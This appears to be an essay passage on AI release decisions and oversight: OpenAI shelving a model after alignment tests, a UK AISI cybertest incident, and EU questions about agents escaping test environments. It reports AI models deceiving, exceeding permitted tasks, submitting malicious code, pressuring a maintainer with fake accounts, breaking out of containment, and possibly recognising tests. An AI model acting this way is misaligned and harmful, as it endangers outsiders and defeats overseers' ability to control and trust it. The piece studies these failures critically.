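### When OpenAI's own tests stopped a release

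OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, having planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

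Unlike Thiokol's engineers, the internal reviewers could point to a standard that the model had failed, so they didn't have to show that it would harm anyone. The planned date suggests that the company had meant to sell the model, so the tests seem to have changed its decision, whether or not any manager argued against them.

Caution also caused only a fairly short delay. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the wait was closer to Challenger's two days than to the years Starliner has lost. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Those requirements would face a harder test if a model failed them when no replacement was nearly ready and a competitor was ahead.

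### Two accounts of the same test

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In October, the institute published its account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

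The two agreed that the conduct was bad, and Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty". It remained unclear why the model had done it and how much it reflected the model's behavior in ordinary use.

One innocent explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the project and its maintainer were part of an exercise. But when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. It may not have believed the institute, but the result makes the innocent explanation less convincing. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so it seems to have been able to recognize the harm.

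The July test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. How much these conditions excuse the result depends on what Anthropic is trying to prove. The test provides little evidence about whether the safeguards stop customers from misusing the model, but it is a clear counterexample to any argument that the model could do harm and consistently chooses not to.

The institute also found that, in the same scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. An overseer could conclude from this that the models had improved or that they had become better at recognizing tests.

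The institute can advise and publish, but it has no legal power to block a release. It also deserves some criticism, because its test exposed a stranger to a risk that the stranger hadn't accepted. Overseers that look for danger under realistic conditions take on their own burden of showing that the test is safe.

### The European Commission's questions

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

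The first dispute may be about whether the law applies at all. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The lawyers' argument looks weak for a model that customers could already use. It is stronger for an unreleased model, because the company never meant to test it outside a closed environment. The Commission could answer that an agent that breaks into somebody else's computer is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developers intended.

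If the lawyers are right, the companies wouldn't have to justify how they contain an unreleased model, even though it can do damage before anyone decides whether to sell it. The rules about release would start too late to cover the incidents that prompted the Commission's questions.

Even if the Commission has jurisdiction, it has to consider how other developers will react. It knows about these incidents partly because the companies disclosed them, and a developer that isn't sure whether the law covers its tests might disclose less.
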